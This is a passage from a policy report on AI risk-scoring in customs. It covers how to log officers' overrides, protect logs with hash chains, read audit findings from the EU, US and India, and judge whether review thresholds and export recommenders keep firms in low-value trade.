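| Reasons shown | Price 29% below the median of 14 earlier shipments, with links to three of them | Whether the officer had evidence to check or only a warning |
| Thresholds in force | Review at a value of $1 million or an expected loss of $1,500; both exceeded | Why a similar consignment went through without review a month earlier |
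| Recommendation | Hold the goods and question the price | Whether the officer's decision was an override |
| Reviewer | Officer 27, drawn at random from six on duty; no reassignment | Whether the importer or a colleague picked the officer |
| Actions and time spent | Opened the file at 10:02, recorded "price doubtful" at 10:09, saw the score at 10:10 and requested the contract at 10:13. Contract arrived at 15:40; officer read it from 15:52 to 16:10 | Whether the officer read the contract, and whether the officer or the importer caused the delay |
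| Decision | Release at the declared value, 16:10 | What took effect, and when |
| Reason for override | The machines come without loading robots, which the price list puts at $190,000 each. The earlier shipments included robots | Whether the release rested on evidence, habit or a favour |
| Later outcome | Entry 61,907, 14 September 2026: auditors found payments of $2 million and no robots | Whether the officer or the model was right |
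| Integrity check | Codes computed from this entry and the one before it | Whether anyone has altered the entry |

The officer spent 29 minutes on the case, while the importer waited almost seven hours. An office that recorded only the times when the officer opened the file and released the goods could mistake this for a six-hour review.

The reason for the override is the most valuable field and the easiest to fill badly. "Price acceptable" would satisfy a program that only checks for an empty box, but nobody could test it later. An auditor can verify the sentence about the robots, and developers can learn from it that their model needs to distinguish machines with robots from machines without them. A short menu of categories is still useful for statistics, provided the officer must also state the fact that settled the case.

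Developers also need the log to record the model version. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, recommended that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) base updates to its cargo-targeting system's weights on assessments of how well the weights perform. An agency can't do that without knowing which weights produced each past score.

### Released goods and random checks

A decision log needs full entries for the declarations the system passed as well as those it flagged. With full entries only for flagged declarations, an office could calculate how many of its flags were right, but it would have little to study when it discovered a fraud that the system had passed. If a firm with a steady score of 1% turns out to have cheated for years, the developers need those old scores and the data behind them to find out why the system missed it.

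The log must also mark which checks were random. Suppose an office inspects 300 consignments and finds 101 frauds. Without the marks, it knows only that about a third of its inspections found fraud. If the log marks the random checks, the office can also see that 250 of the consignments were flagged and contained 100 of the frauds, while the other 50 were chosen at random and contained one. This suggests that about 2% of the consignments it normally clears are fraudulent, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate.

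The log must also record the odds of selection for each random check. If the office picks one parcel in 1,000 and one container in 100, a fraud found in a parcel represents ten times as many consignments as one found in a container. An estimate that ignored this would give containers far too much weight.

A decision log costs little to store. At 10 kilobytes per entry, ten million declarations take up 100 gigabytes. Contracts and X-ray images need much more space, but the office usually has to keep those anyway.

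### Protecting the log from alteration

An officer who released a container for a bribe has a reason to change the log afterwards, and so does a manager whose new model has failed. Append-only storage makes this harder because it accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones. A correction is added as a new entry, as the audit result was for the laser machines. An administrator who controls the whole system may still be able to replace the log with an edited copy.

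A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing a single character changes the code, and with a sound method nobody can in practice find another text with the same code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites entry 48,213, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 48,214.

The administrator could still recompute every later hash, perhaps in a few seconds, so another body needs to hold copies of the hashes. For instance, the customs office could send its latest hash to the national audit office every hour. An auditor who recomputed the chain after a rewrite would then get a different result from the one on file. To avoid detection, the administrator would have to change an entry before a hash covering it was sent, or find an accomplice in the audit office.

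None of this stops an officer from entering a lie. If Officer 27 had invented the missing robots, the chain would preserve the false entry. The office therefore has to keep the contract itself and have someone else re-examine a random sample of overrides. It should also compare the number of entries with the number of declarations, because a hash chain can't reveal a case that nobody logged.

Permanent storage can conflict with privacy law. The new EU customs code normally limits storage of personal data in the EU's central customs data hub to ten years, except for investigations and court proceedings. An office can resolve this by keeping names in a separate file and putting only a hash of the names combined with random text in the chain. When the period ends, the office deletes the names and the random text, and the chain still works.

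### What officials must record by law

Article 60 of the new EU code, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), requires a record of all risk signals, risk analysis results, control recommendations, control decisions and control results. The duty applies whether a check came from national analysis, common analysis or random selection.

This rule is strong for cases that raise a signal, including those an analyst then dismisses, but less clear for others. The code defines a risk analysis result as a finding on a risk signal, so a declaration that raised no signal might leave no record of its score. The article also covers "other relevant information", and the Commission still has to specify what authorities must record. It could require scores for all declarations, along with the model version and the time spent on review, none of which the article mentions.

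The Council of the EU text also requires the data hub to ensure integrity, traceability and "non-repudiation", which means people can't later deny having made an entry. The text doesn't prescribe hash chains or outside custody. Until the end of February 2034, authorities will record decisions on traders' applications in the older systems that the hub will eventually replace.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Ordinary customs scoring is not high-risk, so these duties will apply only to tools such as those that evaluate evidence in smuggling prosecutions. Six months would also be too short for most customs purposes. If an office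 had deleted the laser entry on 2 September, it would have had nothing to compare with the audit result twelve days later.

British guidance is more specific about reviewers. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log each override of an AI decision with the reasons, and to record what reviewers considered before deciding. It also expects them to have a way to re-examine past decisions, for example if a reviewer turns out to be "rogue". The guidance concerns personal data, so a limited company can't rely on it for its own declarations, but a customs office would have little reason to keep a worse log for companies.

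### Tests an office can run on its log

The simplest test compares officers' override rates. If officers override 12% of recommendations on average and the system assigns cases at random, an officer with 200 cases would override about 24. The number would rarely fall below 15 or rise above 33 by chance, so an officer with 60 overrides or none needs a closer look. The rate doesn't show whether an officer's decisions were right, so the office should have auditors check a random sample of each officer's overrides and approvals.

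If some officers handle only chemicals and others only clothing, their rates can differ for good reasons. The office then has to compare officers who handle the same type of goods, which takes more cases.

The log can also show whether assignment was random. Suppose six officers are equally likely to get each case, and half of an importer's 30 declarations go to the same one. The chance of any given officer getting that many is less than 1 in 30,000. The test is worth automating because insiders at Madagascar's main port steered declarations to particular inspectors.

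Managers can use time stamps to find approvals that were too fast for a real review. An officer who releases goods 40 seconds after receiving a 20-page contract hasn't read it, and one whose reviews add up to 11 hours in a seven-hour shift has probably opened several files at once. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the officer read the file, because it can stay open during lunch. Once officers learn that managers look for fast approvals, they may wait before clicking, so the office also needs planted test cases to check whether they are paying attention.

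Auditors can estimate what the review achieves by comparing cases just above and just below a threshold. In the laser example, people review every consignment worth $1 million or more. Consignments worth $950,000 should otherwise be much like those worth $1,050,000. Suppose auditors check 400 randomly chosen released consignments on each side, excluding any that another gate would have caught. They find unpaid duty in 6% of those below the threshold and 2% of those above it.

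Review then seems to remove about two-thirds of the errors, which gives the office a figure for *d* in the expected-loss rule. The estimate is rough, since the true gap could plausibly be between about one and seven percentage points. It would also be too high if dishonest importers understated their prices to stay below $1 million, because they would then be concentrated below the threshold.

### Override records in the European Union

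Auditors who visited five EU member states in 2019 and early 2020 found that officers had overridden between 1.6% and 60% of the system's control recommendations. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Customs controls* (2021), the common rules did not define when an override was acceptable, though non-binding guidance suggested documenting and explaining every one. Some of the five states allowed overrides only in predefined circumstances, while others had officers justify them case by case.

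A high override rate may look worse than it is, because states also cut the number of checks before their systems issue recommendations. The auditors compared how the five states handled undervalued goods of one type from one country. One state ignored consignments below 1,000 kilograms. Two others set no weight limit, but officers overrode about 25% of the recommendations in one and more than 50% in the other.

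Suppose 100 suspicious consignments arrive in each of two countries. In the first, a weight limit removes 60 before anyone sees them. The system recommends checking the other 40, and officers override one of those recommendations (2.5%). In the second, the system recommends checking all 100, and officers override 60 (60%). The countries check almost the same number of consignments, 39 and 40, but only the second has a record of each one it let through. A log should therefore include the cases a filter removed and name the filter. Otherwise an office can lower its override rate by moving the same decisions into software that doesn't record them.

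The European Court of Auditors did not examine the quality or results of the checks, so its figures can't show whether officers in the country with the 60% figure were careless or had good reason to ignore a bad system.

Random checks varied as much as overrides. The five states randomly selected between 0.0067% and 0.5% of the declarations that their risk profiles had not picked, or between 67 and 5,000 per million. If 2% of the declarations were false, 67 checks would find about one false declaration, too few to estimate how many the system misses. One state had no automated random selection and left some random checks to its customs offices, where officers may choose whatever is most convenient to inspect.

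Two of the five states exempted simplified declarations, which let approved importers leave out some details at first, from automated risk analysis. They also exempted the fuller declarations that followed, so neither kind received a score. Simplified declarations made up between 25% and 95% of the total in the states visited. In one state, the auditors compared prices in the two sets of records for July and August 2019. For two of the four products, declared prices per kilogram were systematically lower in the simplified declarations. For one of those two products, the usual test for undervaluation would have flagged about two-thirds of the simplified declarations. A low price isn't proof of fraud, but the state's automated risk analysis didn't cover any of these declarations.

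The Commission also had trouble finding out how member states acted on its risk signals. In 2019, three member states gave no feedback on the electronic forms it used to send these signals, and four responded to only a few. In 43% of the cases with feedback, the country did not say whether it had changed its risk profiles or already had a suitable one. Member states had no legal duty to reply. The Commission accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it intended to make feedback compulsory and add common measures on overrides to the binding rules.

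National auditors can get results when they follow up on a problem. Denmark's audit office reported in 2017 that customs carried out few checks and no random ones. According to the Danish authorities, the office found in November 2020 that customs had doubled the number of checks, and it closed that part of the case.

### Waivers and blank fields elsewhere

The GAO's 2015 audit found that less than 1% of maritime shipments that reached the United States in fiscal years 2009 to 2013 were high-risk, so good records of how officers handled them should have been easy to keep. Officers could waive the examination of a high-risk shipment if it met a "standard exception" or if they could state a specific reason.

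CBP did not have accurate data on how many shipments were high-risk or what had happened to each. The GAO found that the agency had overstated the number of high-risk shipments, including the number that officers seemed to have neither examined nor properly waived. Officers also applied some waiver criteria inconsistently and recorded the wrong reasons for waivers. Some apparent lapses were therefore errors in the data, and nobody could easily distinguish them from real lapses.

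Part of the problem was that the standard exceptions had no common definition. Officials at individual ports had set them from "their experience and institutional knowledge", according to the Washington Examiner's *Border patrol doesn’t screen all high-risk shipments*, so the same log entry could mean different things at different ports. The GAO recommended standard categories and a policy on documenting waivers, and CBP issued new rules. A separate inspection found that Houston's seaport generally complied with examination procedures but did not document waivers well, according to Homeland Security Today's *CBP's Houston Seaport Needs Improved Documentation of High-Risk Shipment Waivers*.

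India's national auditor, the CAG, found that the country's customs software lacked some basic data checks, including in the risk management system for imports. It recommended, according to a summary republished by TaxGuru, that the examination report should not be blank when the risk system has selected a declaration for examination. A blank report could mean that the officer found nothing, forgot to write or never examined the goods. Anyone training a model on these records would probably have to treat all three cases as honest declarations or discard them.

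Another Indian audit found the same problem in decisions on firms' privileges. It examined a scheme that blacklists exporters who break the conditions of their trade authorisations. According to TaxGuru's summary, officials had suspended blacklistings without recording reasons, and there was no limit on how many suspensions one exporter could get. An honest exporter might deserve a suspension while it sorts out its paperwork, but without recorded reasons nobody can tell it from an exporter that got a suspension through a personal connection.

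A good log is also of little use to auditors if the customs agency won't hand it over. Indian customs did not give auditors complete national transaction data, so the auditors carried out traditional checks in 48 of 70 regional customs offices for CAG of India's *Report No. 11 of 2025* (2025) and in 39 of 70 for CAG of India's *Report No. 21 of 2025* (2025). Local checks can find individual errors, but they are much less likely to reveal an importer who declares different prices for the same goods at different ports. If the auditors already held a copy of the log, customs could not limit the audit in this way.

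### Secret criteria and the right to reasons

Customs has good reason to keep some of this information from traders, since smugglers who knew of a weight limit could stay just below it. The EU's decision on financial risk criteria and its guidance are restricted, and CBP treated examples of its waiver exceptions as sensitive. But staff still need clear rules, and the American ports needed common definitions even if nobody outside the agency ever saw them.

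Much of the conflict disappears if the log records the reasons for selecting a consignment separately from the reasons for the final decision. If customs had rejected the $500,000 price of the laser machines, the importer would have needed to know which sales customs had compared them with and which legal method it had used, but not the 12% score or the $1,500 threshold. The importer could then have pointed out the missing robots. The comparison can be sensitive too, because a sale of such a specialised machine may reveal what a rival paid. Customs may therefore have to remove details or show them only to the court.

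This separation doesn't help a firm that customs repeatedly inspects without finding anything, because the reasons the firm wants to know are kept secret. An auditor or judge with access to the full log could check whether the inspections resulted from the rules, chance or an officer's grudge, and tell the firm only the conclusion.

European data protection law already uses a similar procedure for individuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Authorities that use the new customs code to restrict an individual's access to personal data must assess each case, record their reasons and normally tell the person how to complain. They may withhold that notice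 if it would defeat the purpose of the restriction, in which case a later inspector can examine only the recorded reasons.

A hash can make secret reasons more trustworthy. When customs makes a decision, it could give the trader a hash of the sealed part of the log combined with random text, so that nobody can guess the contents. If the trader later appeals, customs shows the judge the sealed part and the random text, and the judge recomputes the hash. A match proves that customs wrote those reasons before the appeal.

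## Whether review rules hold firms in low-value activity

Officers can decide each of a firm's cases correctly and still discourage it from trying new products, because delays and requests for documents add up. This is one form of a wider claim, made most clearly about banks rather than customs, that automated tools lock firms into the trade they already do. Mukewar (2026), in *Without the right data, AI could lock developing countries out*, argues that AI models for trade finance (lending to importers and exporters) have learned mostly from long-established routes such as China to the United States. A model with little data on a route gives firms there a high risk score, so banks lend to them less, the firms complete fewer transactions, and the model never gets the data that would correct the score.

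Mukewar gives the example of a Vietnamese garment maker whose cross-border revenue grows from $5 million to $25 million in three years. He writes that an experienced underwriter would recognise the growth, while a model trained on other routes "treats novelty as risk". Mukewar runs a trade-finance company, and his first remedy is for lenders to train their models on data from digital trade-finance platforms. He also reports that banks reject at least 40% of trade-finance applications from smaller firms in Southeast Asia. Many small firms clearly struggle to borrow, but the figure doesn't show that AI has made this worse.

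Customs inspections can correct a risk score that is too high, provided the firm can afford to keep shipping in the meantime. A bank that refuses a loan has no such check, because it never learns whether the firm would have repaid. Nobody seems to have tested whether customs software makes firms stop shipping before their scores are corrected, so the evidence comes from tax thresholds, ordinary inspections and export statistics.

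### Staying below a threshold

Spain's tax authority has a unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority, but tax rates and filing rules are the same on both sides of the limit. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied accounts from 1995 to 2007 that covered most Spanish firms of about this size. They found that firms clustered just below €6 million. On average, firms reported €94,000 less than they otherwise would have, or about 1.6% of revenue. Those that adjusted to stay below the limit reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less.

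These firms may have held back their growth or merely hidden it. If they had only held back production, materials and wages should both have been a smaller share of revenue just below the limit than just above it. Wages followed this pattern, but the share spent on materials was higher below the limit and dropped sharply above it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that a real cut in production alone can't explain this. Firms below the limit seem to have understated their sales and wage bills and exaggerated their purchases.

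The best evidence of clustering is weak evidence that firms are locked into low-value activity, because many of the firms were larger than they looked. Hiding revenue can still hold a firm back if it has to keep two sets of books or turn away customers who won't pay in cash. In research on Ecuador published by the Cato Institute, some firms understated the scale of their business to "fly under the radar". A firm that understates its costs as well as its sales to look small may even pay more tax than necessary.

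A firm can avoid a threshold for single consignments much more easily than one for annual revenue, because it can split a large order into smaller ones. If a review would cost the scooter firm $300 in delay and a second box adds $150 in freight, splitting an order of chips saves $150. The firm still receives all its chips, so a threshold of this kind is unlikely to keep it small, though it may increase the number of part-filled boxes passing through the port.

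Duty-free limits for small parcels give importers a stronger reason to split shipments than review rules do, because staying below the limit saves duty as well as time. A cluster of parcels below such a limit is therefore weak evidence of the effect of review. The United States partly ended its duty-free treatment of low-value parcels in early 2025. *CBP Should Use AI To Manage Post-De Minimis Inspection Surge* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, recommended that customs use AI to find risky parcels without hiring on a huge scale. The end of duty-free treatment could also help show why importers split shipments. If importers of the affected goods kept splitting them after losing the duty advantage, they would presumably be avoiding paperwork or checks.

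### How much trade a delay costs

The effect of delay is much better established. Uruguay's customs service clears uninspected exports within a day, while inspected ones waited a median of five days in 2011. When a firm repeatedly ships the same product to the same country, chance largely determines which shipments officers inspect. *Customs* (Volpe Martincus, Carballo and Graziano, 2015) uses this chance variation to separate the effect of delay from differences between careful and careless firms. Its data cover all of Uruguay's exports from 2002 to 2011.

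The researchers found that a 10% longer delay reduced a firm's annual exports of the delayed product to the destination country by 3.8%, and one extra day reduced them by 11.4%. The delayed shipment still went out. The loss came later in the year, when exporters sent fewer shipments and some buyers bought less or switched to other suppliers. The results barely changed when the researchers excluded shipments in which officers had found an irregularity.

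Delays reduced sales to new buyers the most. On a simpler estimate, which puts the overall loss at 1.8%, a 10% longer delay reduced sales by 2.0% to buyers who had first bought from the exporter within the past three years. For longer-standing buyers, the loss was 1.1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Volpe Martincus and colleagues suggest that a new buyer can't tell whether customs or the exporter caused the delay. This matters for firms trying to move into higher-value work because a scooter assembler that starts to sell motor controllers, for example, will probably need new customers.

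Other results from Uruguay fit the lock-in claim less well. Firms that had only recently begun to export lost no more than experienced exporters. When a firm sent five or fewer shipments of a product to a country in a year, a 10% longer delay reduced exports by 2.2% instead of 3.8%. A new product would often start with only a few shipments. But the study measured losses mainly within the same year, so a firm with few shipments had less to lose before the year ended.

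The Uruguayan averages also provide a rough check on the $300 cost of a delay assumed in earlier sections. In 2011, the average exporter sold about $565,000 of each product to each country, in about five shipments. An 11.4% fall is about $64,000, or roughly $13,000 per shipment. At a 10% profit margin, a one-day delay would cost the exporter about $1,300 per shipment. A few very large exporters raise these averages, and an importer waiting for parts faces different costs, so $300 may still be reasonable for many small consignments. But at $1,300, reviewing declaration A from the earlier example would lose $734 instead of gaining $246, and the gain from reviewing B would fall from $680 to $80.

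### Inspections in Albania

The scooter firm's main problem is with imports, and the best evidence on imports comes from Albania. The Albanian customs service inspected 42% of import shipments in 2007 and 12% in 2012, after it introduced software that predicts which shipments are likely to break the rules. *Trade Effects of Customs Reform* (Fernandes, Hillberry and Mendoza Alcántara, 2021) found that fewer inspections significantly increased imports, and that the least frequent import flows grew most.

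The overall gain was modest. The World Bank's *Does trade facilitation facilitate trade?*, drawing on an earlier draft of the study, compares it to a tariff cut of 0.36 percentage points and estimates that firms saved about $12 million in 2012, or $4.33 per Albanian.

In the published version, Fernandes and colleagues found that the effect of inspections was almost independent of clearance time, whereas the draft had credited the gain to faster clearance. Something other than delay must therefore deter importers, possibly handling charges, damaged goods or demands for bribes. They found no compelling evidence that importers cheated more when inspections fell, perhaps because most Albanian imports were already free of tariffs. A country that charges tariffs, such as 10% on scooter parts, can't count on the same result.

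According to the World Bank working paper on border inspection described earlier, agencies also inspect infrequent shipments more often than others. If that holds generally, checks fall most often on the shipments they discourage most, which is the best evidence so far for the lock-in claim. But an infrequent import isn't necessarily a step towards higher-value work. It could be a laboratory's first oscilloscope or a shop's one-off order of carnival masks.

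Evidence from Albania also weighs against blaming the software. Officers there had been opening two in five shipments, and when automated selection replaced much of that work, the imports that customs rarely saw gained most. In a country that inspects nearly everything, even a biased model may spare newcomers most of the checks they now face. A new system could still harm them where customs already inspects only 2% of imports.

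Small firms don't seem to suffer more than large ones from a given delay, relative to how much they trade. *The Heterogeneous Cost of Port-of-Entry Delays* found that in Peru, an extra day at a seaport raised importers' costs by about 0.7% for small firms and 0.9% for large ones, while an extra day at the airport raised them by about 1.6% for all firms. *Import Processing and Trade Costs* (Carballo, Graziano and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate, which includes the cost of not knowing when goods will arrive. Cutting the time to trade by 1.5 days would reduce processing costs to the equivalent of a 13% tariff, from as much as 18% in the 2023 version of the paper, or by more than three percentage points per day. If uncertainty accounts for much of the difference between the two papers, a reliable two-day wait may do less harm than one that is usually a day but sometimes a week.

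### Newcomers and trusted traders

Many combinations of product and destination country are rare in trade, so a model has little data on them. Cameron and Naudé (2026), in *Planning and Assessing Export Promotion Activities Using Large International Trade Datasets*, cite US figures for 2005, when exporters made 22 million shipments. More than 40% of these combinations had only one or two shipments, and many had none. An anomaly gate that stopped every rare combination would therefore stop a lot of ordinary trade.

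Some models are designed to detect such combinations. Jeong explains that one of the high-risk patterns in Korea's 2022 cargo model pairs the firm receiving the goods with the type of goods. A firm that changes its product therefore loses part of the benefit of its clean record, because none of its earlier inspections covered the new pair. The pattern can also protect honest firms if it stops one suspicious product from raising the score of everything else they import.

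Extra checks on new trade can be justified, because goods under new tariff codes had the highest fraud rate in the Nigerian data. But more than 96% of those declarations were honest. Suppose customs stops 30% of a new firm's consignments and 3% of an established firm's. The new firm has a 97% chance of being stopped at least once in its first ten consignments, compared with 26% for the established firm over ten consignments.

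Trusted-trader schemes can widen this gap without any change to the risk model. Suppose officers carry out 5,000 inspections a year on 100,000 consignments, 60,000 of which belong to trusted traders. If customs treats all traders equally, it inspects 5% of each group's consignments. If it cuts the rate for trusted traders to 1% but still carries out 5,000 inspections, the rate for everyone else rises to 11%. An administration can avoid this by reducing the total number of inspections, as Albania did.

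The schemes favour established firms by design, since the EU's new code requires two years of regular customs operations before a firm can join the top tier. They probably favour larger firms too. Albanian Customs approved its first eight authorised operators in 2021 and encouraged firms that trade heavily to apply. Albanian Customs' *Green Book 2022 and Priorities for 2023* reports nine operators within a year, so nearly every importer remained outside the scheme. The OECD reports that problems implementing such schemes have helped slow the streamlining of border procedures in recent years.

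None of this shows that small firms face more inspections than equally honest large ones. A customs service could settle the question with a table of trusted-trader status, inspection rates and errors found, by firm size and age. If officers inspected small firms five times as often as large ones but found errors at a fifth of the rate, the service would be wasting its own time and the small firms' time.

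### How export recommenders work

Review rules can at most discourage a new product, while an export recommender suggests what a country or firm should sell next. Most recommenders for countries start from how related products are, which economists infer from the goods that the same countries export. A country that exports beef, for instance, already has some of the pasture, cold storage and veterinary knowledge it needs to export dairy products.

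The usual calculation first works out what each country specialises in. Vehicles made up 22% of Mexico's exports in 2017 but 12% of world exports, so Mexico counts as a specialist in vehicles. The next step is to measure the proximity of two products:

proximity = (countries that specialise in both) ÷ (countries that specialise in the more common one)

Che (2020), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Intelligent Export Diversification*, gives an example in which 17 countries specialise in wine, 24 in grapes and 11 in both. The proximity of wine and grapes is therefore 11 ÷ 24, or 0.46.

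The final step is to calculate a product's density for a country. This is the product's total proximity to goods the country specialises in, divided by its total proximity to all goods. In the invented example below, a country specialises in scooters and clothing but not in circuit boards or power electronics.

| Possible new export | Proximity to scooters | Proximity to clothing | Proximity to circuit boards | Proximity to power electronics | Density |
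|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 80% |
| Motor controllers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 ÷ 1.4 = 21% |

A recommender that ranks products by density would suggest bicycles, another product to assemble, well ahead of motor controllers. *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development* (2025) describes the calculation as equivalent to collaborative filtering, the method online shops use to suggest products that similar customers have bought. This method finds the products that usually come next, whether or not they are worth more than what the country makes now.

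### Whether to follow the recommendations

The main argument for following relatedness is that it predicts fairly well which products countries manage to move into. Cameron and Naudé report that a country is significantly more likely to move into a product within five years if the product's density is higher. Moving into a low-density product is risky, and Che points to Soviet-bloc countries that damaged their growth by pushing into industries unsuited to their resources. Nearby products can also lead gradually to more advanced ones. A country might go from scooters to wiring harnesses, then to simple electronics and eventually to motor controllers.

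Che reports that her algorithms accurately predicted how the exports of fast-growing countries such as China, India, Poland and Chile changed over 20-year periods. This is encouraging, but it tests whether the recommendations match what successful countries did, not whether the advice would have helped other countries succeed. Liu, Zhou and Zhang (2019), in *Enhancing countries' fitness with recommender systems on the international trade network*, simulated countries following such recommendations and concluded that this could make countries, especially developing ones, significantly more competitive. But the simulation assumes that firms succeed in exporting the recommended products, which is the hard part.

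The main argument against following the recommendations is that past exports reflect past obstacles as well as ability. If poor countries have rarely made electronics because their firms couldn't import small batches of chips, a recommender will rate electronics as a poor fit for them. Some methods make this worse. In *Sapling Similarity* (2022), the fact that Zambia exports a product counts against recommending it to Japan, because the two countries export such different goods. By the same logic, Japan's exports would count against recommending those products to Zambia. This approach may well improve the predictions, but it assumes that poor countries will go on exporting different things from rich ones.

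Recommenders can also miss the biggest successes. Cameron and Naudé cite research which found that ceramic bathroom and kitchen fittings sold to Italy made up 23% of Egypt's manufacturing exports. They suggest that countries find such successes partly through experiment and luck. They also object that density ignores demand, competition and transport costs. The Decision Support Model they describe, first applied to Belgium in 1995, puts products and countries through four filters to find realistic markets. This makes the advice more practical, but the most realistic markets may be for goods a country already makes.

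A government can also tell a recommender to favour advanced products. Much of the research on relatedness does this by scoring each product for complexity, meaning how much specialised knowledge it takes to make. Che criticises these scores because they imply that the same products are good for every country. If every country followed the same ranking, many would compete to sell the same goods. Her own method doesn't rank products by merit, so officials must judge whether a feasible product is worth making. She warns against both rushing into advanced industries and remaining in existing ones, and says the recommendations can't replace detailed study of an industry.

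The country's average may be a poor guide to an individual firm. A scooter assembler that has just hired three electronics engineers might be ready to make controllers even though the country's density for that product is 21%.

### Advice to individual firms in South Korea

KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, runs a platform that recommends overseas markets and buyers to firms. According to Asia Business Daily, it can base its recommendations on the product codes a firm enters. A scooter maker would presumably enter the code for scooters and get a list of scooter buyers. The platform can help the firm sell more scooters without suggesting other products to make.

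In a 2021 pilot, 158 firms applied for information on potential partners, and 36 of them went on to export goods worth $420,000 in total, or about $11,700 each. Herald Business reports that the agency now also offers the service to firms with little export experience. Asia Business Daily's *KOTRA AI Trade Support Center Achieves Results in Expanding Exports* reports that 73 small and medium-sized firms in one province made their first exports in a single year with help from the agency's AI support centre. The centre helps with things such as product information in English.

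These figures come from the agency, and some of the firms might have found foreign buyers anyway. Still, they are evidence against the idea that official AI tools mainly serve established exporters. They don't show whether any of the firms moved on to more valuable products, but KOTRA could check this in later export declarations. Asia Business Daily's *KOTRA to Build AI-Based Trade and Investment Platform* describes ten further projects planned over three years from 2026, which would be a good opportunity to start.

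### Review places for newcomers

A customs service could limit how often it stops new firms, for instance to two of their first ten consignments unless officers find an error. This would help honest newcomers, but a smuggler could register a company, use up the limit on two clean consignments and send contraband in the third.

A safer option would be to reserve officers' time for new firms without limiting the checks. Suppose the office from the earlier example, with 84 reviews a day and a backlog of 360 cases, reserved ten daily places for new firms. If about eight of their cases arrived each day, most would get an answer the same day. Other traders would wait longer because the backlog would take nearly five days to clear instead of just over four. A fraudster with a new company would be reviewed sooner but could not avoid review.

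The office should also choose some newcomers at random, whatever their scores, to limit the selective-labels problem.

### Time limits

Volpe Martincus and colleagues estimate that Uruguay's exports in 2011 would have been 3.6% higher if customs had released all inspected shipments within two days, and 5.9% higher if within one. The larger gain would have been worth more than six times the customs service's annual budget. A time limit on inspections therefore looks worthwhile if the service can meet it.

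Meeting a review deadline takes staff. The number of officers inspecting Uruguayan exports fell by 30% between 2003 and 2011, mainly because the state had frozen hiring and didn't replace those who retired. Across customs offices, a 10% cut in inspectors was associated with a 5.8% longer median wait. A strict deadline in an understaffed office would push officers to rush or skip their reviews. The Albanian results also raise the possibility that inspections deter importers for reasons other than time, in which case faster inspections would remove only part of the harm.

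### Thresholds based on expected loss

An expected-loss threshold usually lets small trial batches through without a special exemption. If the scooter firm imports $400 of sample chips at a 10% duty rate, $40 is at stake. Even if the declaration were certainly false, a $100 review by officers who catch 80% of frauds would save an average of $32. An anomaly gate, which stops everything unusual, would still hold the chips. Where the goods aren't dangerous, the office could drop that gate for consignments with less than, say, $100 of duty at stake and lose almost nothing.

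The firm loses this protection if the experiment succeeds and it starts placing large orders. On a $400,000 order of chips, the duty at stake is $40,000, and at the costs assumed earlier a review is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds about 1.2%. By then the firm may have imported chips for a year without building an inspection record. Officers could avoid this by checking the invoices for a few of the small batches after release. The checks would cost more than they recovered in duty, but they would give the firm a record before its first large order without delaying any of the samples.

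### Following firms after a review

Even a fair system with short waits might leave firms in low-value activity, because they may lack engineers, customers or credit. The table shows how far researchers have tested each step of the lock-in claim, and what would test it for AI systems.

| Step in the claim | Evidence so far | Test for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Firms stay below a threshold | Measured for Spanish tax monitoring, where much of the effect was misreporting | Check whether consignments cluster below a customs gate, and add up each firm's split orders |
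| Inspections and delay reduce trade | Measured in Uruguay and Albania | Compare firms just above and just below the score that triggers a hold |
| Newcomers face more checks | Measured for infrequent shipments, not for small or new firms as such | Compare inspection rates for equally honest new and old firms before and after the system's introduction |
| Recommenders steer firms towards similar products | Inferred from how the tools work | Give the advice to a random half of the firms that apply |
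| Firms remain in low-value activity as a result | Untested | Track firms' products for several years after a hold |

Random inspections make the last test possible, because the office can compare new firms it randomly chose to inspect with new firms it did not inspect, and count how many in each group import or export another new product within a year. If 30% of the uninspected firms do, the office would need about 1,250 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 25% among inspected firms. A small country might need to combine several years of data.

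The office also has to choose its measure carefully. When the scooter firm starts to build its own controllers, it stops buying them for $40 each and instead imports a few dollars' worth of chips for each one. Its imports fall as it moves into higher-value work, so an office that looked only at import value would record the success as a decline. Tax records on wages and value added would show the change correctly.

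## Whether automation reduces or entrenches official discretion

Slow checks can hurt any newcomer, but a firm may lose more when an official favours its rival. Many reformers expect software to make such favouritism rarer, because a broker who files online has nobody to bargain with if a program chooses the channel and the officer. Sceptics reply that the bargaining moves to the people who set review thresholds, assign cases and approve overrides. There are fewer of these people, and each of their decisions can affect thousands of declarations. The reformers' best evidence comes from Colombia and the sceptics' from Madagascar.

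### Computerised filing in Colombia

Colombia computerised import procedures at its 26 customs offices one after another between 2000 and 2005. Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda (2017), in *Corruption, Custom Reform and Firm Growth*, argue that officers could extract money from firms because so much depended on their decisions. Computerisation should reduce these opportunities by limiting direct dealings between officers and firms.

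The staggered timetable let the researchers compare offices that had changed with offices that had not. For about 6,000 manufacturing firms, they also compared those that imported before the reform with those that did not. Suppose importers' sales grow by 8% near a reformed office and other firms' sales by 3%, while near an unreformed office the figures are 4% and 2%. The gap is five points near the reformed office and two near the unreformed one, so the estimated effect of the reform is three points.

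Declared imports and tax collections rose at the reformed offices. *The Costs of Bureaucracy and Corruption at Customs* (Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda, 2022) attributes almost 40% of the rise in imports to less under-reporting, and the rest to real growth and importers switching to reformed ports. Clearance times became more predictable, and the authorities prosecuted fewer customs corruption cases.

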